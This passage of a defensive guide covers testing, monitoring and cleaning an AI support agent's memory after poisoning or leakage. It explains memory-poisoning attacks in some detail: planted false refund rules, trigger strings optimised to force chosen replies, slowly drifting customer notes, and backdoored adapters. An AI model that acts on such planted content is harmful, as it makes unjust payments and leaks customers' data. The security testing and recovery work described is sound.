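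*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that salting isolates customers when the cache looks for an exact match, but not when it looks for similar text. *LLMs in Cloud* describes a system of the second kind, SemShareKV, which reuses saved values between users whose prompts have similar meanings. The company should keep private tickets out of such a cache, even though the cache saves memory.

### Keeping a fact in a store or training it into weights

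Suppose a client tells a company's support agent, in a ticket, that it runs an old version of the software with a known security flaw. If this fact is stored in the client's notes, the company can filter it out of everyone else's search results, and staff can correct it after the client upgrades or delete it on request. If the company trains the fact into an adapter that all its clients share, the fact can influence any answer, and no permission check can separate it from the other weights. The company can stop using that adapter, but to remove only this fact, it would normally have to retrain the adapter without the ticket.

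A store also has drawbacks, because recalled notes take up space in the context window at every step and a search can miss a relevant one. An adapter avoids both problems, but Swadha and colleagues point out that changing a rule in an adapter means retraining it, whereas staff can change a rule in a document by editing one line.

For the support company, a sensible rule is to train only on information that every user of the adapter may know and that seldom changes, such as the tone of replies, the format of a bug report and the names of product features. Staff can write the examples about invented customers, so the training data contains no real tickets. Client details, refund periods and internal procedures should stay in the stores. The agent will have to look them up each time and will sometimes ask a client for information that an adapter might have supplied.

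## Testing an agent's memory before and after deployment

The support company has to attack its own agent to find out whether its controls work. A poisoned record does its damage in a later session, so each test must continue past the session that contains the attack.

### One trial, step by step

Staff run the tests on a copy of the agent, with the same harmless stand-ins for the refund and email tools as in the adapter trials. A trial of long-term memory has six steps:

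1. Restore a saved copy of the memory that already holds a realistic number of harmless notes.
2. Plant a false claim through a route that real content takes, such as a ticket or a web page that the agent fetches.
3. Let the agent finish the ticket, then search the store for the claim.
4. Open a new session with an empty context window and ask a related question, such as a request for a refund.
5. Record the agent's tool calls as well as its reply.
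6. Run more ordinary tickets, checking the store and the agent's actions after each one.

Typing the claim straight into the database would be quicker, but that tests tampering and skips the write step. Staff should try every path on the company's diagram and look for any it leaves out. For example, the recommendation prompts that Microsoft found arrived in links that filled in the user's message. If the support chat accepts a question through its web address, a stranger can use a link to write the first message of a customer's session.

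A search for the exact words in step 3 would miss a reworded claim. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to decide whether the store held the whole text, a reworded version, a fragment or none of it. The model can also make mistakes, so the company should compare the model's judgments with human labels on a random sample of cases, as Dash and colleagues did.

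Step 6 is included because an agent can make new copies of the poison. MemoryDojo puts one malicious text into a tool result, then gives the agent ordinary office, travel, banking and Slack tasks for up to 60 sessions. When the researchers tuned the text to the memory system A-MEM, the agent recalled a copy made after the first session in 63% of the later sessions where it recalled the poison.

Each trial also needs two controls. In the first, staff give the agent the same page without the false claim, to measure how often it pays wrongly anyway. In the second, they include the false claim but switch memory off, to measure how many failures have nothing to do with memory. They then repeat the clean and poisoned trials with the defence on, and use the clean ones to count how many legitimate notes the defence discards.

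### What a published success rate counts

Studies use the same abbreviations for different things. ASR usually stands for attack success rate and RSR for retrieval success rate, but their meanings vary:

| Study | ASR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Share of attempts that the agent stored | Share of stored attempts that changed later behaviour |
| Yang and colleagues | Share of runs in which the attack worked in the session that delivered it | Share of later sessions that recalled any of the poison |
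| *InjecMEM* | Share of successes among questions that retrieved the record (ASR-c) or among all related questions (ASR-j) | Share of related questions that retrieved the record |

*InjecMEM* describes an attack in which the attacker sends the agent a single message, and the memory system stores it word for word. The first part of the message is full of words about a topic, so that later questions on that topic retrieve the message. The second part is a short string that makes the model give a reply of the attacker's choosing. An automated search with access to the model's weights finds a string that works at different positions in long and varied prompts.

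On a memory system called MemoryOS, related questions retrieved the record 46.5% of the time, and the model then gave the attacker's reply 76.6% of the time. The end-to-end rate is therefore

$$0.465\times0.766\approx35.6\%.$$

Even this figure depends on when the test stops. The system retrieved the record for 61.4% of first related questions but only 35.4% of the first 50, as newer conversations accumulated. If the model followed a retrieved record equally often throughout, the end-to-end rate would be 47% for the first question and 27% over the first 50.

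Multiplying MPBench's rates in the same way, as in the earlier table, gives about 37% for explicit commands on Hermes (42.67% × 86.33%) and about 9% for conditional commands on OpenClaw (67.89% × 13.79%).

Studies also differ in whether they count tasks or whole runs. In one MemoryDojo experiment with the memory system Memora, the attack changed 5.3% of later tasks, but 45.2% of runs contained at least one such task. A company can use the first figure to estimate its losses per ticket, but the second is a better guide to how many planted records will eventually cause harm.

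### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the agent makes no wrongful payment in 100 independent trials. A true failure rate of $p$ would produce that result with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. For $n$ trials without a failure,

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 100 trials and no failures, the bound is about 3%. Lowering it below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and lowering it below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

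The trials must also be independent, so staff learn more from varied attacks than from repeats of the same one. A hundred repeats of one malicious page measure only how the agent handles that page. If staff write 10 pages and run each 10 times, and repeats of the same page nearly always give the same result, the 100 runs are closer to 10 independent trials, for which the bound is 26%.

Conditional rates are based on only some of the trials, so their samples are smaller. If the agent stores 18 of 100 planted claims and acts on none of them, its conditional use rate is based on 18 claims, and the 95% upper bound on that rate is 15%. Comparisons of defences need even more care. If attacks succeed in 20 of 100 trials without a defence and in 12 of 100 with it, the 95% interval for the reduction in the success rate runs from about −2 to 18 percentage points, so the defence may have had no effect.

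### Attackers, models and memory size

A memory system can pass a test that uses standard attacks and still be vulnerable to an attacker who tailors attacks to it. *InjecMEM* tried three existing attacks on MemoryOS, and all three scored 0%. In MemoryDojo, an automated search tailored the malicious text to each memory system. On one system, Letta, this raised the share of later tasks affected from 15% to 46%.

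Those attackers designed their attacks for the memory system. The company's testers should also design theirs to get past its defences, as in the adapted attacks on Kimi's optimised rule. The testers get the system prompt, the filter and the result of each attempt, and can revise their attacks a fixed number of times. They then measure the final versions on new cases, since results from the cases used for tuning would exaggerate the danger.

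An attack's success on one model may be a poor guide to its success on another. *InjecMEM* optimised a string on Qwen2.5-7B that, once retrieved, worked 78.4% of the time on that model but never on the 3B and 14B models of the same family. A string optimised on the 1.5B and 7B models together worked 36.8% of the time on the 3B model and 64.2% of the time on the 14B model. *Bad Memory* (2026) likewise found large differences between systems, models and attackers' goals. However, *InjecMEM*'s original string still worked 75.6% of the time on a 7B model fine-tuned with LoRA, so the support company's adapter is no protection against someone who downloads the same base model and prepares an attack on it.

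Test results also depend on how much is already in the agent's memory. Letta had the highest share of affected tasks in MemoryDojo's first experiment, but no affected tasks once its memory held about 50 earlier conversations. A test on an empty memory can therefore exaggerate the risk. It can also miss risks that grow with use. *Remembering More, Risking More* tested eight memory designs for office assistants and found that the same agent's safety changed substantially as its memory filled. The support company should test with an empty memory, a month of notes and a year of notes.

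*MemPoison* by Gao and colleagues (2026), which shares its name with the trigger attack described earlier, found that filters admit harmless-looking records that do harm only when a search returns them together or a trigger appears. Testers should therefore split some of the false claims they plant across several tickets.

Staff also need a set of ordinary tickets that the agent can complete only by using its memory, and they should report the results for each kind of ticket as well as the overall average.

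### Attacks that single steps don't reveal

MemoryDojo tested tuned attacks on a memory system called Graphiti. The agent carried out the attacker's goal during the poisoned session in 4 of 93 runs, and in at least one later session in 28 runs. The later sessions gave the attack more chances, but a tester who stopped after the poisoned session would have missed most of the affected runs.

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague studied delayed effects in 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The colleague describes the results in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. Two of the four kinds of attack, slow drift and backdoor triggers, could escape checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. The risk also didn't always rise steadily, as some attacks looked more suspicious at one stage and less so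 at the next before they finally developed.

A customer could make the support agent's notes about him drift slowly over four tickets. The agent might first note that he is a long-standing customer, then that staff usually help him quickly, then that they rarely ask for receipts, and finally that he needs no refund check. Each change is small, but comparing the first note with the last reveals the problem.

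The study appeared in IEEE Access, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), which also notes that tests with constructed attacks can't measure how common such attacks are in practice. The article in Stuff gives no detection rates. The advice that testers should judge the whole sequence and keep going after they first see something suspicious still holds, and it matches MemoryDojo's results.

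### Monitoring in operation

Testing before launch covers only the attacks somebody thought of. Microsoft found that the effect of recommendation prompts varied between platforms and changed as products changed. The company running the agent should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, a prompt, the memory software or the adapter, and monitor the live agent between tests.

Marked test records are an easy way to detect leaks. Staff create an invented customer whose notes contain a random string, and put a different random string into a staff-only document. A program then searches replies, emails, web requests and other customers' context windows for both strings. No legitimate session should contain either, so false alarms should be rare. The search misses paraphrases, so the records should also mention an invented product name that would probably appear in a paraphrase.

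To detect poisoning, the company can set alerts on unusual writes, such as a session that saves far more notes than normal, a changed procedure, or nearly the same new sentence in several unrelated customers' notes. The last pattern suggests that many sessions read the same malicious page. An attack on a single customer's notes would not produce that pattern.

The sequence of an agent's tool calls can also reveal an attack. In *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, Leong (2026) studied agents that look up a stored fact, such as where to send data, through a visible memory tool. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to recall the fact before sending an email, which it rarely did in sessions that leaked nothing. A rule that flags this sequence would raise constant alerts for the support agent, which looks up notes before most of its emails. A narrower rule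 could flag an email if the recipient's address appears in a recalled note but not in the ticket. If the software loads notes automatically, as Hermes does, there is no memory call to detect.

The company can also replay a small sample of tickets with memory on and off, using the stand-in tools. Staff should run each version several times because the model's output varies between runs. Differences in tone or contact method are normal. If the agent requests a refund only with memory on, staff can remove the recalled notes one at a time to find the cause. The replay takes several extra model runs per ticket, and it can't detect poison in the retrieval store or the adapter, which stay on in both versions.

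### An acceptance sheet for the support agent

Adapter tests need to try many possible triggers. The training data for the coding-agent backdoor in *Kerkoporta* (2026) includes copies of the sessions used to make the poisoned examples that contain neither the trigger nor the attacker's action.

In the sheet below, "300 attempts" means 300 varied attacks by testers who know the defences. If none succeeds, the upper bound on their success rate is just under 1%. Where ordinary code enforces a rule, a few test cases on each route are enough. Before testing starts, the company should also set a minimum score on ordinary tickets and reject any set of defences that falls below it.

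| Store | Threat | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Poisoning | Pages and tickets that ask for refunds or emails, before and after compaction | No action outside the fixed limits in 300 attempts |
| Context window | Leakage | Timed guesses at another customer's cached text; pages that ask for notes in a link | Guesses no better than chance; no outside link or image loads |
| Context window | Tampering | An edited history sent from a customer's browser | The server ignores every edit |
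| Retrieval store | Poisoning | One and five copies of a false refund period | The agent uses the billing system's period in 300 attempts |
| Retrieval store | Leakage | Requests for a marked staff-only page, some just after a loss of access | The page never reaches the model |
| Retrieval store | Tampering | A changed text, embedding and source label; a deleted passage | The integrity check reports all four |
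| Long-term memory | Poisoning | False exemptions through every write path, with refund requests many sessions later | No undue refund in 300 attempts |
| Long-term memory | Leakage | Requests for another customer's marked note, by search and by ID | The note never reaches the model |
| Long-term memory | Tampering | A false exemption typed into the database | The log records the change, and the agent pays nothing |
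| LoRA adapter | Poisoning | Varied trigger phrases before sample tickets, with memory kept between sessions | No unjustified action in 300 attempts |
| LoRA adapter | Leakage | A search of the training examples for real customers' details | None found |
| LoRA adapter | Tampering | One changed byte in the weights; a changed scaling factor | The server refuses to load either file |

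## Removing poisoned or leaked content after an incident

An attack may still succeed against an agent that passes every test on the acceptance sheet, so the support company needs a cleanup plan.

### The order of work

1. Stop further damage. Staff switch off memory writes, document imports and adapter training, disable the refund and email tools, and handle the affected tickets themselves.
2. Preserve the evidence. They copy the stores, logs and adapter files to a place that the agent's accounts can't write to.
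3. Find the entry point, such as a web page or a stolen password, and close it.
4. Find everything the agent derived from the bad content.
5. Restore each store.
6. Test the restored agent on a copy, with stand-in tools.
7. Notify the people affected.

Staff should copy the evidence before they delete anything, because they can't trace a deleted note back to the page it came from. They should close the entry point before restoring the stores, or the next import may bring the same page back. If the agent leaked a password or an API key, staff should replace it immediately, even before these steps, because deleting it won't remove it from whoever received it. If the agent leaked personal data, the law may set a short deadline for reporting the leak, so staff should tell the company's lawyers on the first day.

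Recovery means something different for each store:

| Store | How to recover it | Copies that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Discard the session and start a new one | Saved sessions, compaction summaries, saved model state |
| Retrieval store | Delete the passages and rebuild the index | Embeddings that the index only marks as deleted; relations in a graph |
| Long-term memory | Repair the affected records, or roll back to an earlier state | Derived notes and procedures, history files, backups |
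| LoRA adapter | Unload it; if it was merged into the model, reload a clean copy of the original model | Later adapters trained on the same examples |

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

The first sign of poisoning is often a wrong answer. If the answer log lists the passages the model read, staff can start there. RAGForensics, a tool from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looks for the responsible passages in a retrieval store. It starts with a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

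1. It runs the question through the store's own search and takes the top five passages.
2. A language model judges whether each passage pushes towards the reported answer, ignoring whether that answer is true.
3. The tool removes the passages that do and searches again.
4. It stops once five passages have passed the check.

Suppose the top five results for a refund question include three copies of a false 60-day rule. The first round removes them, and three lower-ranked passages take their places. If one of those is a fourth copy, the next round removes it too.

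In tests with three attacks on three sets of questions, RAGForensics classified 97.4–99.6% of passages correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean passages and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones. It also remained effective when attackers added a sentence claiming that the passage supported the right answer.

However, every report in these tests came from a successful attack. A customer could also report a correct answer as wrong, and the tool would then probably flag the genuine policy, because the judging model doesn't check whether the answer is true. Staff therefore have to confirm the error first and read the flagged passages before deleting them. The tool also can't trace attacks that aim for random wrong answers instead of a particular one. If the support agent still gives the same wrong answer after the clean-up, the cause lies elsewhere, possibly in its notes, its adapter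 or the base model.

*MemAudit* (2026) does a similar job for long-term memory. After an agent takes a harmful action, *MemAudit* ranks the agent's stored records by how much each contributed to that action and how far it stands out from the others.

Scanning the whole memory for suspicious text works much less well. PurgeBench plants 30 harmful records in a memory and gives each clean-up a combined score from 0 to 1 for removing the poison, keeping legitimate records and preventing the poison's return. OWASP's content detectors scored 0.036, because they look for injections and leaked secrets rather than plausible false facts. Provenance records and rollback worked best, though *memorywire*'s developers built PurgeBench and were testing their own format.

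### Copies that survive a deletion

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (*Forget the Lineage*, 2026) tested deletion in Mem0. They had it take notes on 60 messages, some of which contained secrets, and then deleted every note returned by a search for the subjects of those secrets. Mem0 removed 20 notes, but six secrets remained in its history file, which keeps the text of deleted notes.

When an agent rewrites content, it creates copies that are harder to find. In a larger test, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations. A 7-billion-parameter model then wrote summaries and lists of facts from the conversations, copying 60 of the secrets word for word. After ordinary deletion of the original messages, someone with access to all the files could recover 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting every record with its own key and destroying the keys of the deleted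 messages still left 67 recoverable, because the model's summaries and lists had separate keys.

Derived procedures cause the same problem after poisoning. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Shang and colleagues in which an agent distilled new skills from its earlier work over several rounds. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. The researchers assumed perfect knowledge of which skills were derived from the harmful ones, which a company won't have unless it records what the agent was reading when it wrote each procedure.

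### Repairs that follow dependencies

With such records, staff can limit repairs to what the bad content affected. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that withdraws everything derived from a bad record before repairing any of it. The method then rebuilds the withdrawn items from sources that are still valid, and returns each item to use only after validating it and the items it depends on. On two benchmarks, this cut exposure to invalid memories from 69.8–94.3% to 0%. It recovered 91–94% as many valid replacements as repairing everything, at 57–76% of the cost. The 0% result depends on having complete records of which items influenced which others.

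Cleaning an agent's memory doesn't correct work the agent has already done. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to identify a new button in a page header. Three memories contained the same wrong label: the raw evidence, an observation drawn from it and a short stored answer. Methods that only deleted these memories didn't get the right answer, but the paper's method did, because it also reran affected steps of the task. According to *When Evidence Changes* (2026), this method keeps any step with independent support and, of the rest, reruns only those that matter for the answer. Lin and colleagues note that some faults still recurred.

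The main design choice is what counts as a source. LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, uses the strictest rule, under which a note's sources are everything in the context window when the model wrote it. The system encrypts each derived note with a key computed from its sources' keys:

$$k_o=\text{HKDF}\big(k_{p_1}\,\Vert\,\cdots\,\Vert\,k_{p_m}\,\Vert\,F(S,t_o)\big).$$

Here $k_{p_1},\dots,k_{p_m}$ are the sources' keys, $t_o$ is the note's identifier, and $F$ uses a secret $S$ to compute a value for each identifier. HKDF, a standard function, combines these into one key. To delete a message, the system changes $S$ so that nobody can compute $F$ for that message again. Nobody can then derive the key of any note written with that message in context, even if the note survives in an old backup. With LinEra, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

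The rule also destroys notes that have nothing to do with the deleted message but were written while it was in the context window. If users delete a random share $p$ of all turns (single messages), a note with $f$ turns behind it survives with probability of about

$$(1-p)^f.$$

For $p=1\%$, a note based on 4 turns has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 180 turns has a 16% chance. Ameur and colleagues measured the effect for two ways of taking notes:

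| | Summaries of whole sessions | Notes on four turns at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns behind a note | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Notes erased when 1% of turns are deleted | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after deletion | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rewriting the lost notes | 27.9 | 31.8 |

(The score is F1, which measures how closely the answers' wording matches the correct answers, out of 100. It covers only questions whose evidence survived the deletion.)

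Short windows therefore make deletion much less disruptive, and the model answered better with them even before anything was deleted. However, with short windows it copied 68 of the 71 secrets word for word, compared with 60 when it summarised sessions, so incomplete deletion would leave more behind. Rewriting the lost session summaries took 19 minutes on one GPU, and a company could easily spare that time after an incident. All the models in these tests had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may copy more or less.

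LinEra is designed for secrets, but staff can also use its dependency records to find every note a false rule may have influenced. They can then withdraw and rewrite those notes without destroying any keys.

### Rolling back the whole memory

If the dependency records are missing or incomplete, the company can restore the agent's memory to a state from before the attack. ChronoMem, by Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. A rollback loads the chosen snapshot and deletes all later versions. Those include the versions that show how the attack happened, so staff have to copy them before rolling back.

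A rollback also removes every legitimate note made since the snapshot. The support company keeps each customer's notes separately, so it can limit this loss to the affected customers.

Staff should pick the snapshot from the write log. ChronoMem also accepts plain-language requests, such as undoing a particular update, but on a benchmark of long conversations it picked exactly the right version only 20.5% of the time. A rollback also works better than telling the model to ignore everything after a certain point. Llama-3.1-8B's answers scored 36.1 after a rollback, compared with 19.3 when it had the full history and such an instruction.

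Snapshots conflict with deletion requests. Suppose a customer asks the company on 10 March to delete a note about her stay in hospital, and on 21 March staff roll her notes back to 28 February. The deleted note returns. Lin and colleagues' rollback requirement rules this out:

$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t,t_0))=P_t(L(M_{t_0})).$$

$L$ is the memory the agent can use, $M_{t_0}$ is the old state, and $P_t$ applies every deletion and permission change still in force at the present time $t$. To do this, the company needs to keep a list of deletions outside the snapshots. The list can contain only record numbers, so that it doesn't preserve the deleted text.

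The old snapshot still contains the note. The company could delete all snapshots after 30 days, but then it couldn't roll back an attack that went unnoticed for longer. Destroying encryption keys, as LinEra does, makes the note unreadable in every snapshot, provided nobody has backed up the old keys, and leaves unrelated notes usable. The evidence copy also contains the note, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date that the company's lawyers have approved.

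Neither rollback nor repair can take back an email or refund the agent has already sent, and Su and colleagues explicitly exclude such effects from ChronoMem's scope. Staff have to go through the tool log, starting when the bad content arrived, and deal with each action separately.

### Testing whether the content is gone

The company could ask the agent to clean up its memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, the agent saved malicious content during an ordinary task. The researchers then copied the poisoned memory, using one copy to see whether the content caused harm and another to test the clean-up. The clean-up request was the same in every case and didn't identify the malicious content.

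On average, the agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of the poisoned cases. They kept all the legitimate memories they were supposed to keep in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. A test that checked only for the poison would have missed the frequent loss of legitimate memories. Results varied widely between combinations. With GPT-5.5 as the model and A-MEM as the memory system, the agents did both in 93% of cases on OpenClaw but only 24% on Hermes.

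A secret may also survive in records that never state it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations, along with ordinary messages from which a reader could work each one out. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. After the researchers deleted the messages that stated a secret, the model answered noticeably fewer questions when it had to rely on the system's own search, but it still recovered 85–99% of the secrets when it was given the surviving evidence directly.

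They then had a model choose ten more messages to delete from twenty search results. Deleting the right five or fewer messages would have been enough for any secret, but 39–76% of the secrets remained recoverable. Often the search hadn't returned the messages that needed to be deleted. Searching more widely and still deleting only ten messages worked better than deleting all twenty original results.

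The second measure assumes that someone has already gathered the right records, so it overstates what an ordinary user could learn. But it is the better test for an incident, because an intruder who copies the store can search it however they like.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) adds a control by comparing an agent that saw a secret before its deletion with an otherwise identical agent that never saw it. With Qwen2.5-7B, one direct question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two thirds of cases and never from the second. The memory included a summary that repeated the original messages word for word, so the result shows that one overlooked copy can expose a deleted secret, but not how often real systems leave such a copy. Even when only the separate parts of a secret remained, with a public rule for combining them, three models rebuilt it in 62–99%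 of cases.

Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted message reduced recovery to zero, but the benchmark had a complete record of those summaries. The study also found that some apparent passes were scoring errors, because the model had disclosed the secret outside the field that the scoring program read. The support company should therefore search the agent's full replies.

### A false refund rule, from discovery to a clean state

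Suppose the support company hasn't yet connected the refund tool to its billing system. On 1 March, the import program copies a community page that says customers on annual plans have 60 days to request a refund. The real limit is 14 days. On 20 March, an accountant notices nine late refunds.

Staff switch off memory writes, imports, adapter training and the two risky tools, and take over all refund tickets. They copy the stores, logs and adapter, and record a hash of each file.

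The answer log for one of the refunds lists the community page. A RAGForensics-style search finds a second page with the same claim and also flags an old manual page about a discontinued plan that did allow 60 days. Staff delete the two false pages, mark the manual page as expired and rebuild the index. Because both false pages came from the same website, they also remove that site from the list of approved sources.

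Next, staff look for content derived from the false pages. The dependency records list 31 customer notes that the agent wrote with one of those pages in its context window. Only 14 mention a refund period, but a reworded claim would be easy to overlook, so staff withdraw all 31 and have a model rewrite them from the remaining sources. They also withdraw a saved refund procedure and a procedure for plan changes that the agent had built on it. The notes on two more customers have no source labels, so staff roll them back to 28 February and reapply a deletion request that one of the customers made on 10 March.

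The company trained a new adapter on 15 March, and four of the sessions in its training data contain the 60-day answer. Staff unload this adapter and reload the one from February. They remove the four sessions from the training set and will train the next adapter from the original base model.

Staff test a copy of the restored agent with 300 varied refund questions, alongside a control built from the stores as they were on 28 February. The restored agent gives the 60-day answer twice, and the control never does. The cause is a cache of finished answers that nobody had put on the diagram. Staff empty the cache, add it to the diagram and rerun all 300 questions without a failure. They also check that the agent can still complete ordinary tickets that depend on its notes.

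The company lets customers keep the nine refunds, because its own agent had told them they were entitled to the money. The tool log shows 22 emails that gave the wrong period, and staff send each recipient a correction. Staff then turn memory writes, imports and email back on, but keep the refund tool off until it checks every payment against the billing system.
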